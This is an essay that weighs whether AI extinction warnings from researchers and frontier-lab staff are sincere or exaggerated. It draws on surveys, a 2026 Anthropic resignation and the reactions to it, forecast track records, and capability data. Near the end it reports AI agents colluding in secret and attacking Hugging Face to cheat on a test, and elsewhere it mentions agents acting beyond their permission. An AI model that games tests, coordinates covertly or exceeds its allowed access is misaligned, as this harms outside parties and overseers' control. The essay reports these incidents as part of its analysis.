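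Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, in which case more sceptics would become concerned if they read it. But people who are already worried about AI are also more likely to read about it and pick up the vocabulary. Knowing a subject's vocabulary probably correlates with believing in it, whether or not the belief is sound. People who can explain how a vaccine trial works probably trust vaccines more than average, and people who can explain what it means for Mercury to be in retrograde probably trust astrology more than average.

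An experiment within the survey was a better test of whether learning changes minds. Field randomly assigned participants to read either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. This is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter, since only 87 people reached that stage and reading a short passage is not the same as studying a subject. Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly *less* about ordinary machine learning, which a critic could cite just as fairly.

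In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9 per cent chance of human extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5 per cent among those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues accept that people may think about the subject because it worries them.

### Academics and company employees

In the AI Impacts survey, people in industry were no more alarmed than academics, which is evidence against the idea that researchers believe in the danger because their employers profit from it. Both groups gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment. People in industry were, if anything, a little more hopeful, with a median of 30 per cent for an outcome that is "on balance good", compared with 25 per cent among academics.

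The medians could be equal despite a modest difference, because so many people answer in round numbers. "Industry" presumably also includes researchers at many companies that have never issued extinction warnings. The figures therefore can't show whether people at OpenAI or Anthropic were more worried than everyone else.

Field separated people who work on AI safety from other researchers. The table gives each group's average agreement with three of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

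| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

On all three, people in industry were less worried than academics, though the averages appear to come from only 14 people in industry and seven safety researchers. The differences between industry and academia are small enough to be due to chance, but the safety researchers still stand out clearly. Their jobs depend on the danger being real, though many presumably chose them because they were already worried.

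These results count against the discounting inference, at least for ordinary researchers. They bear less on the interest claim, because an executive could exploit a fear that the company's own researchers don't share.

Nobody seems to have published a similar survey of frontier company employees. The closest substitute is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them had signed by July 2026. They warn of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it down. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement shows that many insiders were willing to express concern publicly, but not what share of employees they were or how likely they thought extinction was. An anonymous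 survey could measure both, and could compare employees who own shares with former employees who have sold theirs.

### Who chose to answer

The most common objection to these surveys is self-selection, since worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, for example, declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey. Its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also fund work on catastrophic risk.

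AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10 per cent said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 per cent, and are unlikely to have taken part because they felt strongly about it. Grace points out that much of the funders' money went on paying participants, to get a more representative sample.

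This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey, but it is less convincing as an answer to the concern that researchers who think the whole subject is silly don't take part. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a way to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them cited the harm they thought such research would do, including drawing attention away from "systemic problems".

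The audience at the Harvard book talk gives some idea of how a sample of enthusiasts would answer. Before the talk, their average answer to a question Kestin and Soares had adapted from AI Impacts' survey was about three times the researchers' 16.2 per cent. The audience answered more than two years later, and the wording was slightly different, but such a large difference suggests that people like them did not dominate the AI Impacts survey.

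Other surveys give lower figures. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and co-authors asked AI researchers about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and the median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. In 2022, 36 per cent of computational linguists surveyed thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues, who report both results, had a response rate of 15 per cent in their own survey, and the survey of linguists reached only about 5 per cent of its target population. The exact level of concern is uncertain, but in all these surveys it extended well beyond a few company employees.

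### Whether the field shares one culture

In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median probability of 10 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5 per cent among those who took theirs in North America and Europe. Critics who agree with Cal Newport that fear of superintelligence came out of a subculture may suspect that AI researchers picked it up from one another, but if the belief were a Californian fashion, researchers educated elsewhere should share it less.

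Still, all these researchers publish in the same places, and academics also gain status and grants if AI turns out to be as important as they think. Comparing academics with company employees therefore doesn't separate people with a stake from people without one. A forecasting tournament in 2022, which Grace and colleagues also describe, came closer. Its participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

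| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |

Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars, usually a few months or years ahead. Their median of 0.38 per cent was about an eighth of the AI experts'. This is the best survey evidence for critics who think people close to AI overrate its dangers. But the superforecasters knew less about AI, and success at predicting elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. The experts on nuclear and biological weapons also knew less about AI and had little reason to promote it, but their answer was close to the AI experts'. Even the superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 260, which is a very high probability for the death of everyone.

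### Numbers without a method

Some critics think nobody should give such numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, replied that most people would take this for an expert estimate, like an epidemiologist's forecast of deaths. Epidemiologists have earlier outbreaks to study, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong, without inventing a probability.

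An experiment that Grace and colleagues cite shows that these estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. College graduates' estimates of the risk from AI fell nearly a millionfold when researchers gave them examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". A drop that large would turn 5 per cent into about 1 in 20 million.

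AI Impacts doubts that its participants would change their answers that much. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million would probably write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. Researchers who have thought more about AI have presumably met other examples of unlikely events, yet they give somewhat higher estimates rather than much lower ones. But nobody has tried the same experiment on a large sample of AI researchers, which would be an easy way to check.

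Survey organisers can also misreport what their experts meant. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts it surveys repeatedly to track how their views change. It asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. After criticism, it changed the wording to match the question, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

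Gold's objection applies most strongly when someone with an impressive title gives a number without a method behind it. "More than 10 per cent" may then add little to "I think this is a serious danger", although it is clearer about what the speaker believes. AI Impacts admits that its participants' forecasts are not very reliable, but gives two reasons for collecting them: the survey disproved the once-common claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and governments have to act on some guess about the future, even if they never write it down.

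Neither reason makes the guesses correct. If thousands of researchers share a mistaken assumption, surveying more of them only shows more precisely how common the mistake is. In 2023, participants in AI Impacts' survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey.

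## The Anthropic resignation of September 2026

Surveys of AI researchers reveal little about the views of employees at frontier companies. But after a resignation in September 2026, several employees spoke publicly, under their own names, about what they and their colleagues believed.

### What Coxon and his colleagues wrote

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had spent about three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. He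 wrote that Anthropic's staff had grasped it, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected every rival to be less responsible.

*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes Coxon's post in full. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He claimed that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately".

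Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act on human goals and values), agreed less than 90 minutes later. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Maxwell notes that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, so he was warning about future systems.

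Other employees and one former employee joined in over the next two days. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces many of their posts, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Nolan and Lichtenberg, 2026) reports others.

| Who | Employer | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Marks | Anthropic | The more senior the employee, the more concerned they are |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | Coxon's account is "broadly accurate" |
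| Anna Wang | Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | Coxon's view is common among Wang's peers |
| Drake Thomas | Anthropic | He would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | He has no estimate for literal extinction, but humanity will be lucky if AI goes well at this pace |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind until June | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone |

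In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) also counts OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who answered Coxon. But Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" seems to come from an essay he published two days before the resignation. That makes it slightly better evidence, because he wasn't reacting to the excitement. On 9 September Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, in which case "most people could die".

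Anthropic and OpenAI said much less. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that neither responded immediately to the Associated Press. According to paddo, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CNN interview on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), published the same day, he said the industry had lied about AI's risks "for too long". But he did not accept Coxon's suggestion that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary. He wrote in his first essay on pacing the frontier that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

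### Whether the insiders meant it

Coxon gave up money as well as a job. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees must stay for six before their equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep. If he had waited two more months, he would have had vested equity less than two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still has equity in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI too, and the ban he suggested would probably reduce the company's value. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon was leaving the industry.

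He did become famous, and at 27 he may benefit from his interviews on CNN, Fox News and ABC. But if he wanted fame, his warning served his own interests rather than Anthropic's.

Coxon's account of private conversations matters more for the interest claim. He reported that executives sounded more frightened at the office than in public. If extinction warnings were a sales tactic, the reverse would be true, and a disgruntled former employee would be well placed to expose it. Marks's remark about seniority supports Coxon, since senior staff presumably talk to executives more often.

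This is still hearsay, because Coxon's post named no executive and quoted no conversation. The replies also came only from employees who chose to post, and a colleague who thought the fear was silly had little reason to say so weeks before a share sale. The replies show that some senior people at Anthropic fear extinction, but not how many. Five of the seven people who agreed, counting Hubinger, worked there. Coxon's description of OpenAI's staff also fits poorly with his statement that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone.

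Some of the replies were riskier to make than others. Zeteo asks whether Thomas and his colleagues would really give up their equity once the share sale made it valuable, since such a promise is easy to make before anyone has to keep it. Hubinger took more of a risk by telling the public that his employer had no plan for its central problem.

### Checking the doubts about Coxon

Critics said that Coxon had barely worked at Anthropic, but accounts of how long he was there conflict. He told Axios four months, while paddo cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July and mentions critics who say six weeks. If he joined in July, he had been there for ten weeks at most, not four months. Four months fits what he said about vesting, and Anthropic could easily have contradicted him if it were false. Marcus, who rejects Coxon's forecast, thinks some of the false figures may come from an inaccurate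 AI-generated profile, and says Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Coxon therefore knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic, although most of the people who confirmed his account were Anthropic employees.

A second doubt concerns Coxon's job. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a former safety researcher, but by his own account he worked on pretraining. He therefore had less expertise in controlling AI than some viewers would have assumed. But he is also a more disinterested witness, because his job, unlike a safety researcher's, did not depend on the danger being real.

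The third doubt is about publicity. According to paddo, sceptics found that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. If these timings are right, he had spoken to a reporter beforehand and perhaps to campaigners too. As paddo points out, people who resign with a public message often give a newspaper the story under embargo. Campaigners who want a pause have their own interests, but these do not include selling Anthropic's products. It would matter much more if Anthropic had arranged the coverage, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

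Some critics went further. Marcus describes a thread that, "without real evidence", portrayed Coxon as a Democratic operative, and paddo considers claims about money from AI safety fellowships weak, though unanswered. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, complained that Coxon wanted governments to regulate AI at home and abroad, which he had said openly.

Whatever Coxon's character, his testimony also adds little to what outsiders already knew about how dangerous the systems are. It is about what people believed and the pressures they felt. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he told its reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

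### A sales tactic or a justification

Hubinger's reply attracted as much suspicion as the resignation. Newport found the replies from Anthropic more shocking than Coxon's posts. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a terrible gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing" before a share offering that might value the company at $2 trillion.

Hubinger's and Coxon's statements would have been strange marketing for Anthropic, which presents itself as the most careful of the leading companies. Hubinger had just told its prospective shareholders that the company did not know how to make superintelligence safe, and Coxon had told them that the company was irresponsible. A company that wanted to profit from fear would more likely say that the danger was enormous but under its control.

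The theory of a deliberate sales tactic therefore fails for these warnings, because the people who gave them seem to have believed them, and one gave up a job and unvested equity to speak. A particular executive could still be exploiting the staff's sincere fears, but a critic who makes that accusation needs separate evidence, and Coxon's account of private fear is evidence against it.

Richard Seymour's version of the charge could still be right, because it doesn't assume that anyone lied. He argues that belief in the danger helps people in the industry justify building the technology. Coxon described the same reasoning at Anthropic, where people thought that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He also told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. Marks, whose thread The Code archived, wrote that he works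 at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely. He may be right that he does more good there than elsewhere, but someone with mistaken reasons would say the same thing.

Seymour's theory explains the people who stayed better than the one who left. Coxon shared their fear, and it made him stop building.

Some of the harshest critics, who once accused people warning of human extinction of deceit, now call them deluded. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" but portrays him as deluded by the industry around him rather than dishonest. Sean Goedecke, a blogger who has been on the fringes of the AI risk community all his adult life, also thinks the belief is sincere but is torn about whether it is true. He thinks the recent behaviour of AI agents bears out many early worries, but extinction still seems too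 silly to him to believe.

### Replies from Marcus, Ball and Cantrill

Marcus values Coxon's posts as a report of what people at the two companies were thinking, and accepts Hubinger's reply as corroboration. But he doubts that people who train models know much about the rest of the world, including how wars work. Even a superintelligent machine that wanted to destroy humanity would need a way to kill every last person, and Marcus says he has never seen anyone on that side give a sophisticated explanation of how it would. This objection is stronger than one about the motives of those giving the warnings, because it concerns whether extinction could happen.

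His argument about money is less convincing. He writes that every time "doomers" scream that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". Investors have put in billions, but he doesn't show that they would have put in less without the warnings.

Ball objects to how the media presented the warning. He finds it odd that a junior researcher set off a panic by repeating what others had said for years, and he quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter said only, "Wow. Oh my god." Asking where the estimate came from would have been more useful.

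Ball also blames the industry for treating technical progress as practically a law of nature. Coxon, who at least partly agrees, asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or demand different conditions.

Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, began his reply, *The contagion of fear* (2026), by confessing to a prank. He writes that he and some friends once ran into a university computer room the week before final exams and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. Students pulled out cables and lost their work, and some refused to believe the pranksters when they admitted the truth. Cantrill concluded that because people have to trust experts about technology, experts should be very careful about frightening them.

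He calls Coxon "more vector than index case", meaning that Coxon probably caught the fear from others and passed it on. As the fear spreads, the number of frightened experts starts to look like evidence for it. This is the best objection to counting the colleagues who agreed. Their posts are good evidence that the fear is common at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone if the colleagues all learned the fear from the same arguments and from each other. The comparison with the prank is less fair, since Cantrill knew there was no virus.

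Cantrill also argues that engineering takes physical work as well as intelligence, and he thinks robots are not on course to do that work soon enough to fit the warnings. He adds that AI can act in the physical world only as far as people permit. The Hugging Face incident weakens that point, since the OpenAI model did things nobody had permitted, though only to other computers. On biological weapons, Willison (2026) quotes him asking, "can we please have a biologist weigh in on this?" The request is reasonable, because Coxon had mentioned such weapons without explaining how AI would produce one that could kill everyone.

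Cantrill cites Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and puts the burden of proof on the people giving the warning, while Huw Price put it on those who dismiss such warnings. They are answering different questions, because people can doubt a claim and still take precautions in case it is true. For example, a school that receives a bomb threat will usually evacuate before anyone finds a bomb.

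Cantrill attributes the 10 per cent figure to both Coxon and Hubinger, though the post he links to contains no figure. Coxon had written about the end of this decade, and Hubinger about the next ten years. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) worries that people similarly turn Coxon's "could" into a date when they repeat it. A forecast of extinction by 2030 would require separate arguments that AI will have dangerous abilities by then, that people will deploy it, that it will defeat the safeguards, and that it will then kill everyone.

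### What followed

Coxon's first post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Fortune (2026) suggests that the Hugging Face incident had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong. Lichtenberg adds that the public had turned against data centres earlier in the year. If so, anger about a present harm helped an extinction warning spread, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that present harms and extinction warnings compete for attention.

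Lichtenberg also suggests an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo cites, saw a *preference cascade*, in which people reveal a belief they had been hiding once others do the same. Mowshowitz's explanation probably fits employees better, since many had been worried for some time and more than 1,000 had signed a public statement in July. Lichtenberg's probably fits the public better, since most people had no hidden opinion about superintelligence to reveal.

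Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and he arranged a briefing for senators. In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. A pause or ban could restrict Anthropic's own business, so this reaction would have been a bad result if the company had planned the episode to sell shares.

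The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, the security experts who spoke to Hall wanted tighter oversight because of incidents already on record, but saw no need for panic. Someone could support that oversight without accepting any estimate of the chance of extinction.

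The resignation affected public debate much more than policy. According to paddo, Sanders had been drafting his bill before Coxon posted, and the US government's framework for reviewing new models was still voluntary and unpublished in mid-September. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking for a federal law to make testing mandatory. By then, OpenAI had released another model and Anthropic had sold its shares. Anthropic's six-week training delay fell well short of the ban on improving models that Coxon had suggested.

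## Whether the warnings exaggerated what AI can do

Jacob Coxon and his colleagues seem to have believed what they wrote, but sincere people can still be wrong about the technology they build. A warning might exaggerate what AI can do today, how soon it will do more, or how likely it is to kill everyone. Critics who say the warnings inflate the technology often switch among these, but a warning can be wrong about one and right about the others. Outsiders can test what AI does today and check dated forecasts once the date arrives, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a very capable AI would wipe out humanity.

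### GPT-2

Critics still cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs, which was new at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse, so it released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. Many news outlets ran headlines saying that OpenAI thought the full model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI was more tentative in its announcement, where it called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

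OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they estimated anyone could reproduce for about $50,000. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported its research partners' findings that readers gave the model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

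The critics are right that OpenAI overestimated GPT-2, whose text became incoherent too quickly to be much use to a propagandist. But OpenAI correctly predicted how people would misuse better models. In May 2024 it reported that five covert influence campaigns had used its newer models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience. OpenAI's 2019 warning came several years too early and made the misuse sound bigger than it has so far turned out to be.

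Dario Amodei was one of the GPT-2 paper's six authors, so the warning about GPT-2 is part of the track record of people who warn about AI today. But that warning was about the misuse of one product, not extinction, and it could be checked within a few months.

### Predictions that have come due

The table lists some well-known predictions by people who have warned of extinction and by people who doubt the warnings.

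| Who | When | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | AI will read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Ten years later, hospitals still hired radiologists, and many were short of them |
| Paul Christiano | 2021 | 8% chance that AI reaches the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached it in July 2025 |
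| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2021 | At least a 16% chance of the same | AI reached it in July 2025 |
| Yann LeCun | 2022 | No model trained only on text will ever learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI will be smarter than any person, probably by the end of 2025 | It was not |
| Gary Marcus | January 2025 | AI agents will be unreliable all year, except perhaps in narrow uses | Mostly correct |
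| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | True at Anthropic by that autumn, according to Amodei, but not of programming in general |

These few famous examples can't show which side forecasts better overall, but they suggest that the two sides make different kinds of mistakes. Musk and Amodei expected too much too soon, as did Hinton, who had not yet begun warning about extinction. LeCun predicted that AI would never do something it then did almost at once. He could reply that describing what happens to the table isn't the same as understanding it, but that claim is harder to check than his original prediction. Marcus did better by predicting only that AI would stay unreliable for another year.

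People who fear AI don't always overestimate it. Christiano thinks superintelligence could kill most people, yet he had considered the Olympiad result very unlikely. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 also underestimated how soon AI would solve hard mathematical problems.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) makes the simplest version of the critics' argument, which is that technology executives have warned of lost jobs and unimaginable risks for years and "none of that has come to pass". Jones also cites Bill Gates's prediction in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, and Musk's prediction fifteen years ago that people would reach Mars within ten. These were promises rather than warnings, but they are a good reason to distrust dates given by executives. They are a weaker reason to dismiss the danger. Jones thinks that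 AI could help build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and complains that exaggeration makes people take those risks less seriously.

The deadlines for some of the more important predictions have not passed. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published in April 2025, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that by the end of 2029 AI would not manage three of five tasks, which included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. AI now looks less likely to manage the cooking than the proofs by then.

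### What AI could do in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can do paid freelance work, such as designing products, analysing data and animating videos. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as what a professional delivered. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, developed the index with the data company Scale AI. The center probably would not have published a test on which AI did so badly if it had wanted to make AI look powerful.

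On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model had scored 41.3 per cent. Two other leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent. Anthropic has an interest in a high score, though it did not design the test. A client would still reject most of Fable's work, but its score is more than 16 times the 2025 figure, so critics can no longer rely on that figure.

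The mathematical results of the same autumn require less trust in anyone's claims. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. In the first days of December, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, and an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the website LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months. The companies chose which results to announce, but several of the proofs have versions that a computer can check line by line, regardless of who wrote them.

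This is very hard to reconcile with the claim by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna that language models cannot reason and amount to a Magic 8 Ball. The proof is valid even if, as they could argue, the model has no idea what it means, and the extinction warnings are about what AI can do rather than what it understands. However, mathematics is unusually favourable to AI, because a model can try thousands of approaches with little effort and quickly find out which ones work. Success there doesn't show that AI could run a factory or win a war.

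OpenAI's own research is closer to what the warnings are about, since many of them depend on AI learning to build better AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that the company's agents completed without human help:

| How long the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
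| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different results. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. They are also expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI in a day.

All these figures are OpenAI's estimates, published in *Research acceleration* (2026), and they include guesses about how long a person would have needed. OpenAI would like investors to think its agents are productive, so the 46 per cent deserves some suspicion. The 25 per cent is more believable because it is unflattering.

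Outside testing also found limits. In June, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether companies might lose control of their AI agents, tried Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reports that the model solved some tasks no public model had solved before, but sometimes misread subtle instructions. In an open-ended research task, it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably carry out research projects lasting several weeks, but acknowledged that its tasks were too easy to establish how much the model could do.

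METR is better known for its graph of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. In its original study, that length doubled about every seven months, and people on both sides of the debate have extrapolated from the trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the programming tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers. These are good reasons not to use the graph to predict when superintelligence will arrive. The Remote Labor Index, which used real projects, also found rapid improvement.

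Most businesses have seen little financial benefit from AI so far. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, *The state of AI*, 37 per cent of companies said AI had affected their operating profit at all, the same share as before. McKinsey sells advice about AI, so it had no obvious reason to make the technology look disappointing. Perhaps the systems are less useful than their test scores suggest, or companies take years to reorganise around a new tool. Either way, someone who concluded from the warnings that AI was already transforming every business would have overrated it.

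### AI's share of AI research

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 30 November 2025) is the most direct attempt to test the warnings against evidence. El Louadi argues that AI can cause the kind of catastrophe they describe only if it keeps improving itself, it acts strategically on its own, and its goals become lethal in a way nobody can correct. El Louadi found that none of these had been observed in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good first described an "intelligence explosion". People had invented every major advance in AI and, in a phrase El Louadi quotes from another review, controlled the research "at every stage".

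Two of the paper's graphs are less informative than they look. One shows AI improving along a smooth line, with no sudden acceleration. El Louadi calculated this line from the growth of computing power, using a known formula that relates a model's error to the computing power used in training, and did not plot measured results. The calculation leaves out new training methods, so the line would have stayed smooth even if AI had been inventing better ones. The other graph shows spending on research rising from $52 billion to $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The best models were already scoring around 90 per cent on MMLU, so they had little room to improve.

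The fact that something hasn't happened in a long time is also weak evidence that it won't, if there was no reason to expect it yet. For most of those sixty years, no computer could write a working program from a description, let alone design a better AI.

El Louadi's conclusion about self-improvement was reasonable in November 2025, but later developments have weakened it. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the series, announced that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but it based that estimate on ratings from its own models,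 so the figure is not independent evidence.

If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35 per cent faster, because a project that used to take 100 days would take 74. AI would have to eliminate half the work to double the speed, and nine tenths to make research ten times as fast. The tasks AI does badly, such as writing code to serve models, therefore limit the overall speed. OpenAI expects this and says overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures. The same arithmetic suggests that the speed could rise sharply if AI learned to do the last few tasks.

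Outsiders have checked some of this. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, drew on extensive access to the company. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main question.

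METR's view of Anthropic's models has changed, however. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Anthropic's February models automating research was very low, because they weren't capable enough. It was scathing about the company's evidence, a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still considered the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

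Sustained self-improvement, in which AI designs its successor without people, has still not happened. People at OpenAI set the priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide what to release. But AI now does a substantial part of the work that would lead to self-improvement, and that part has grown quickly, so Jones's October 2026 claim that there is no evidence of it no longer holds.

### Whether "rogue agent" stories are publicity

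El Louadi also found no sign of AI acting strategically on its own. In 2026 several AI agents did things that nobody had asked for, at the expense of people outside the companies. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes three cases:

- In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take a test separately found a way to communicate. About 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, an outside company, as part of an attempt to cheat.
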